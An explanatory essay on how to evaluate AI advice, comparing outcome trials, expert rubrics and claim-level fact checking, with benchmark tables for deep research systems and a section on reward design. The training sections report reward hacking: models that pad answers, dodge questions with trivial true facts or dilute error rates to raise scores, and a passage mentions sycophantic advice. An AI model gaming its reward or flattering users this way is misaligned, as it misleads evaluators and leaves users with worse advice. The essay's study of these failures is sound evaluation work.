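An evaluator who cares about outcomes might prefer trials to rubrics, but it may take 30 years to learn whether advice about a pension was right. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes a study that avoided the wait by comparing AI advice with the recommendations of standard economic models. It found that following the advice would bring people closer to those recommendations. This comparison is useful, but like a rubric, it grades advice against an expert standard.

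Even short trials lag behind the technology, so a developer may have replaced a chatbot by the time a trial shows that it is safe to rely on. Otis and colleagues tested GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and the studies of health and personal advice tested GPT-4o and other models from 2024. Bean and colleagues published their results in 2026, more than a year after collecting the data.

Chance is a problem because serious outcomes are rare. Suppose that treatment fails for 2.0% of patients and better advice would reduce this to 1.8%. By a standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs this many patients in each group:

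$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.02\times0.98+0.018\times0.982\,]}{(0.02-0.018)^2}\approx 73{,}000.$$

That is about 146,000 patients in total, or 15 times as many as in the Kenyan clinic trial. That trial's researchers estimate that a study might need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on hospitalisation or death. Randomising clinicians instead of patients, as they did, usually raises the number needed.

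Trials on that scale are expensive, and evaluators must repeat them for each new model, whereas they can reuse a rubric. Experiments with invented cases are cheaper. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, not counting the cost of writing the scenarios and running the study. They measured decisions instead of health, but they still found a failure that tests with exam questions and simulated patients had not revealed.

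Evaluators also have to choose which outcome to measure. In the Kenyan clinics, recovery and patient satisfaction were about the same with and without AI, but the AI group's antibiotics cost less, so a health ministry and a patient could reasonably disagree about whether the tool had worked. The timing of a trial also matters. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial of a well-being app for US students, examines whether the app raises well-being or keeps it from declining. If students usually feel worse as exams approach, an app that kept their well-being steady would seem to have no effect unless the trial had a comparison group.

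Advice can also affect people and outcomes that a trial doesn't measure. Cheng, who studies sycophantic AI advice, worries that such advice will make people worse at handling uncomfortable situations with others (Stanford, 2026). If a chatbot encourages a user to avoid a difficult conversation, the user may feel better for weeks while their partner does not. And if a dying patient chose stronger pain relief that harmed their kidneys, a trial that measured only kidney function would record a failure.

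Finally, good advice can turn out badly. A patient who considers a bleed no worse than a stroke is right to take the stroke drug from the earlier example, even if that patient later bleeds. Bad advice can also turn out well. If a chatbot failed to send men like the one in the anaemia example for an examination, most of them would still be fine.

Because a large randomized trial averages out luck in individual outcomes, it can show whether access to a chatbot helps people overall, but not whether a particular recommendation was sound. An expert has to judge that by what the adviser knew, or should have asked about, when giving the advice.

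## How well do these methods complement claim checking?

An outcome trial can show that a chatbot's advice failed to help people without showing what was wrong with it. The other methods examine the answer itself, and each is suited to finding different faults. In the table, "yes" means a method is designed to catch a fault, and "partly" means it catches the fault only under some conditions.

| Method | Invented fact | Harmful advice built on true facts | Omission | User's situation ignored | Bad inference | Poor presentation |
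|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-level factuality score | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Advice rewritten as claims | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Expert-written rubric | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Pairwise expert preference | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Action-level ratings | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Assessment of reasoning | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
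| Outcome trial | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly |

Rewriting advice as claims catches harmful advice only if the rewritten claim keeps the patient's condition. An expert comparing two answers may notice any of the faults, but the choice doesn't show which fault led to it. A rubric catches a bad inference if one of its criteria states the right inference, as some of LexRubric's criteria do.

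Rubrics complement claim checking well because they cover the most faults and are weakest at catching invented facts, the one fault that claim checking handles well. Action-level ratings would also complement it, since they don't assess facts at all.

### The back-pain answers under a rubric

Under VeriScore, the dangerous back-pain answer (A) scored 1.0 and the safe one (B) scored 0.55, but B ranked higher under a simple rubric. Suppose a physician writes another rubric that also gives a little credit for describing the drug.

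| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen and similar drugs in kidney disease | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Offers an alternative | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Gives the urgent warning signs | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Correctly describes how ibuprofen works and the usual tablet strength | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| Total, out of 20 | | −6 | 17 |

B still scores far higher than A (0.85 versus −0.30), even though A now earns 3 points for its true facts. B loses those 3 points because it says what kind of drug ibuprofen is but not how it works, an omission that matters little to someone who shouldn't take it.

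The rubric can also miss serious errors. Suppose answer C is answer B plus a sentence saying that adults can safely take 8 grams of paracetamol a day. That is twice the usual maximum and could destroy the person's liver. No criterion mentions the dose of paracetamol, so C gets the same score as B, 17 out of 20.

A claim checker should reject the sentence about the dose. That leaves C with three supported claims out of four, so its precision falls to 0.75. Its F1@8 is 0.50, only slightly below B's 0.55, because B's score was already low for having few facts. An evaluator who pairs a rubric with claim checking should use precision, or better still the list of rejected claims, because the rubric already covers what the answer should contain.

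### Do rubrics make claim checking redundant?

Even a good rubric does only part of the work of claim checking, though a third of HealthBench's criteria concern accuracy. An expert usually writes a rubric before the answer exists, so the expert can list the facts an answer should state and some mistakes it is likely to make, but not every false statement it might contain.

One way around this is to write criteria after reading the answers, or to include a general criterion such as "makes no false medical statements". Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics describes both kinds, including "fact-checking" rubrics that compare an answer with outside sources. To apply a general criterion properly, however, the grader has to find each factual statement and look it up, which is claim checking. A grader that skips this step is relying on its own memory.

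In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how well rubrics detect false statements. They were building rubrics to train "deep research" systems, which search many sources and write long reports with citations. Most developers start with a question and ask a language model what a good report should cover, but Zhu and colleagues started with the evidence. A model broke a topic into smaller and smaller questions, found documents that answered them, and then wrote both the research question and the rubric from those documents. The average rubric had seven criteria, about four of which concerned particular facts.

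The test used 750 reports and a corrupted copy of each, with three to five facts changed, such as a name, a date or whether a finding had been replicated. A language model then scored both versions with the same rubric. The rubric got a full point if the original scored higher and half a point for a tie.

| How the rubric was made | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| From the evidence, together with the question | 93.87 |
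| From passages found by searching with the question | 86.80 |

Both kinds of rubric did well, since a rubric that couldn't distinguish the versions would score 50. The gap between them was 7.07 points, with a 95% interval from 5.20 to 8.93. Criteria evidently expose errors better when they include specific facts from specific documents.

Zhu and colleagues describe the shortfall as 46 undetected corruptions for the evidence-based rubrics and 99 for the others. A tie loses only half a point, so the true numbers could be up to twice as high. If every failure was a tie, the evidence-based rubrics missed the changes in 92 of the 750 pairs (12.3%).

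The test was also easier than finding one false statement in an ordinary answer, because a rubric could succeed by catching any of several errors. Suppose that each report had four changed facts, that every failure was a tie, and that each change had the same independent chance of lowering the score. The chance of catching a single error would then be

$$1-0.123^{1/4}\approx 0.41$$

for the evidence-based rubrics and about 0.28 for the search-based ones. Real errors won't be independent, but the calculation suggests that a score of 94 is compatible with missing more than half of isolated errors.

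The conditions also favoured the rubrics because the system that wrote the reports had trained on questions from the same collection, with their evidence-based rubrics as its main reward. Its reports therefore probably discussed the facts in the criteria more often than another system's would. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that reports from nine commercial systems contained an average of 25 to 87 checkable statements, depending on the system, and four factual criteria can't cover 87 statements.

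### Do quality and factuality rankings agree?

An evaluator could save money by using only one kind of score if the best-written answers were always the most accurate. Wang and colleagues' study is a good test of this because they scored the same reports for both quality and accuracy. Each system wrote reports on 100 research tasks. One language model rated quality out of 10, using some criteria common to all tasks and others it wrote for each task. A second model searched the web for evidence on each checkable statement, including those without a citation, and labelled it right, wrong or unknown.

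The systems date from 2025. The last column of the table comes from dividing the average number of wrong statements by the average total.

| System | Quality | Statements per report | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.51 | 87 | 76.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.53 | 57 | 60.7% | 10.8% |
| OpenAI | 7.28 | 46 | 76.2% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 7.17 | 37 | 72.4% | 9.0% |
| Doubao | 7.06 | 81 | 69.5% | 9.2% |
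| Grok 4 | 6.92 | 47 | 61.8% | 11.5% |
| Perplexity | 6.86 | 61 | 58.9% | 14.8% |
| Manus | 5.95 | 58 | 82.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek | 5.25 | 25 | 76.4% | 7.2% |

Across the nine systems, the rank correlation between quality and the share of right statements is about −0.08, so a system's rank on one barely predicts its rank on the other. The correlation is still close to zero (0.08) if the systems are ranked by how rarely they were wrong instead.

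The quality and accuracy rankings differ only because of three systems. Claude ranked second for quality but eighth for accuracy, while Manus ranked eighth for quality and first for accuracy. DeepSeek wrote the shortest reports and ranked last for quality but third for accuracy. The other six systems are in the same order on both measures. Quality and accuracy may often go together, but a buyer who looked only at quality could not tell that Claude was an exception.

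Wang and colleagues caused some of the disagreement by telling the quality model not to create task-specific criteria about factual accuracy. Scores from a rubric with such criteria would probably match the fact-checker's more closely. The scoring was also imperfect. The fact-checker matched human experts on 73% of 80 statements, although a review of 20 of the mismatches found the fact-checker right in 70% of them. The quality ranking was more stable, with only Doubao and Qwen swapping places when GPT-5 replaced Gemini as the rater.

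Other studies compare the quality of reports with how well citations support them. In *ResearcherBench* (2025), OpenAI's system covered the most rubric points (0.70), followed by Gemini's (0.69). When either system cited a source for a statement, the source generally supported it. But citations supported only 34% of the content in OpenAI's reports, compared with 59% in Gemini's. Perplexity's reports had nearly as much supported content as Gemini's (56%) but covered far fewer rubric points (0.48).

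Zhu and colleagues report an even larger contrast on questions about scientific literature. Perplexity's deep research system had a higher rubric score than Ai2 ScholarQA, a tool for searching scientific papers (91.6 against 88.1), but its citation precision was about half as high (47.3 against 92.4).

Citation scores are a weaker check than looking up each claim, since a source can support a statement and still be wrong. They also depend on what the evaluator counts. Gemini had by far the most effective citations in *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), about 111 per report, but Perplexity cited more accurately. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) warns that redundant or low-quality sources can inflate that benchmark's citation score, so a system may score low only because it was selective.

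### Factual errors and health scores

Deep research reports are mostly analysis, not personal advice. The closest evidence on advice comes from OpenAI, which publishes factual error rates as well as HealthBench scores. When it launched GPT-5 in 2025, it released error rates for seven models on HealthBench conversations. One chart covers inaccuracies in the hard set, and another covers errors in urgent situations, where the model has to recognise that someone may need immediate care.

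| Model | Inaccuracies | Errors in urgent situations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 (main) | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5 (thinking, mini) | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| o1 | 11.1% | 18.5% |
| o4-mini | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| o3 | 12.9% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 15.8% | 20.6% |

The two rankings mostly agree here, with a rank correlation of 0.82. All three GPT-5 models beat all four older models on both measures, as one would expect of a new generation. But o1 had slightly fewer inaccuracies than o3 and more than five times as many errors in urgent situations. Someone choosing between those two on factual accuracy alone would have picked the one that was much worse in an emergency. (The charts use different conversations, which may account for some of the gap.)

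More recent results follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compares two new models, Sol and the smaller Luna, with GPT-5.5 Instant. Both cut the rate of factual errors by about 60% on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. On HealthBench Professional, however, Sol raised the score from 38.4 to 54.0, while Luna raised it only to 44.1. Both measures rank the new models above the old one, but the factual error rates give little indication of how much better Sol is at helping clinicians. Again, the two tests use different prompts, and the factual test also covers law and finance.

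GPT-6 Astra then improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both respects, OpenAI reported in September. When one company's models improve generally, scores on almost any two tests will rise together. Comparing models of similar strength from different companies is more informative, and Wang and colleagues found that the rankings diverged in those comparisons.

### Training on factuality alone

Training a model on a score shows more clearly what the score leaves out, because the model gets worse in ways that don't affect its reward. Models trained on rubrics alone pad their answers and make more false claims. Training on factuality alone causes different problems.

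Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with VeriScore as part of the reward. They found two ways for a model to raise its score without becoming more useful. It can say less, because one correct fact is easier to produce than 50. It can also change the subject. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

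To discourage this, the researchers designed a reward with three parts. If an answer makes $T$ claims and the evidence supports $F$ of them, the reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\, W,$$

where $W$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards precision, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much the second and third parts count.

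The next table gives averages over six sets of factual questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so a win rate below 50% means the answers became less helpful overall.

| What the reward included | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
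| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained for precision and detail had the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. By VeriScore's measures, its answers also had far more supported claims than before. However, the researchers found that the model had filled its answers with true but general statements that had little to do with the question. Training for relevance as well as precision lowered precision by less than two points and raised the win rate by almost 11 points.

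Answers didn't always get shorter, and even the model trained for precision alone made more supported claims than the original. But in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model learned to avoid errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. When the researchers rewarded it for being more informative and ignored accuracy in that part of the reward, its accuracy on three factual benchmarks was the lowest of the versions they tried. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guards against brief, uninformative answers by adding a general reward for answers that people would prefer, along with a penalty for excessive length.

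All of these experiments used factual questions, and language models judged helpfulness in Chen and Kulikov's study. Nobody has shown directly what factuality training does to advice, but the reward gives a reason to worry. The version with the best win rate sets $\lambda$ to 0 and $\mu$ to 0.1. Under it, back-pain answer A has eight supported claims out of eight and earns 8/9, or 0.89, while B has three out of three and earns 3/4, or 0.75. Even if the judge recognises that B is better than the reference answer and A is worse, B gains only 0.1, for a total of 0.85. Training would still push the model towards A, which recommends ibuprofen.

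### Adding the scores together

The obvious way to combine both kinds of score is a weighted sum, which Zhu and colleagues use as their training reward. The rubric counts for 50%, citations for 20%, format for 20% and search tool use for 10%. A report whose citations score zero can therefore still earn 0.8 out of 1.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a Chinese medical model, describes what can go wrong when a developer simply adds a penalty for false claims to a rubric score. The developers had trained an earlier version mainly on rubrics. Once it met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details that could earn more points, which made false statements more likely. They therefore added a fact-checker that runs alongside the rubric grader.

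If the penalty is the share of claims that are false, a model can lower it by adding true but trivial claims. An answer with two false claims out of ten has an error rate of 20%. Adding 30 such claims lowers the rate to 5%, although both false claims remain. A heavy penalty instead makes the model too cautious, so it writes less.

To prevent dilution, the developers group claims that mean the same thing and give more weight to those closest to the content of the answer. They also vary the penalty with the rubric score. If $R$ is the rubric score and $e$ is the weighted share of claims that the checker refutes or can't settle, the reward is

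$$R-\frac{e}{1+e^{*}},\qquad e^{*}=\exp\big(-50\,(R-0.85)\big).$$

The penalty is almost zero when the rubric score is below 0.75 and almost at full strength above 0.95. This is meant to teach the model to give useful answers before it has to get every fact right.

This formula may work as a training schedule, but it would be a poor way to grade advice. An answer with a rubric score of 0.60 could be full of false claims without losing any points. A higher rubric score can also lower the final score. If a fifth of the weighted claims are false, an answer with a rubric score of 0.80 gets about 0.78, while one with a rubric score of 0.90 gets 0.72.

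Speeding up the checks creates another risk. Checking thousands of claims during training is slow, so the developers reuse earlier verdicts for claims with similar wording, which cuts searches by about 85%. They acknowledge that this can confuse claims with slightly different doses, an error that a checker has to catch in advice about medicines.

### Separate scores and a veto

Under a veto, any serious error fails the answer, as in a driving test. The table applies three rules to the back-pain answers. The average weights the rubric score and precision equally.

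| Answer | Rubric | Precision | Average | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommends ibuprofen | −0.30 | 1.00 | 0.35 | Fails |
| B: the safe answer | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.93 | Passes |
| C: B with a dangerous dose of paracetamol | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Fails |

The average ranks the answers sensibly, but it gives a score of 0.80, which looks good, to an answer whose advice could kill someone. The ranking also depends on the weights. If F1@8 replaced precision, A would rank above B whenever the rubric had less than about 28% of the weight.

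The veto gives the right result for all three, and it needs both methods because the rubric catches A's recommendation and the claim checker catches C's dose. Someone also has to decide which errors are serious, since a wrong date for the discovery of ibuprofen shouldn't fail an otherwise excellent answer. An evaluator could have experts rate the harm a false claim might cause, much as NOHARM's physicians rate actions. The safety-adjusted ranking on the MOOVE platform has no such threshold.

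False alarms are the biggest practical obstacle. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, which would be very good by current standards. An answer with 30 true claims would then have a

$$1-0.98^{30}\approx 45\%$$

chance of at least one false alarm. If every rejection triggered the veto, almost half of these flawless answers would fail, and longer answers would fail more often. An evaluator can reduce this by counting only claims that evidence contradicts, not those it leaves open, and by having an expert confirm each serious error before it counts. Most of the doubtful statements in Wang and colleagues' reports were unknown, not wrong, so the first step alone would remove many of the flags.

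Reporting the scores separately is the safest default when the evaluator doesn't know who will use them. *DRBench* (2025) does this for business research, with one score for factuality and another for the quality of the report. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) adds a third score, for redundancy. A hospital and a student can then weight accuracy and readability differently. But a company can also advertise whichever score makes its product look best.

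As with HealthBench, publishing the rate of serious errors next to the average helps. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the launch of GPT-5, does this for facts. About 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, but 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For GPT-5 with thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The chart also shows 7.7 correct claims per response for o3 and 7.2 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 didn't reduce its errors simply by making far fewer claims.
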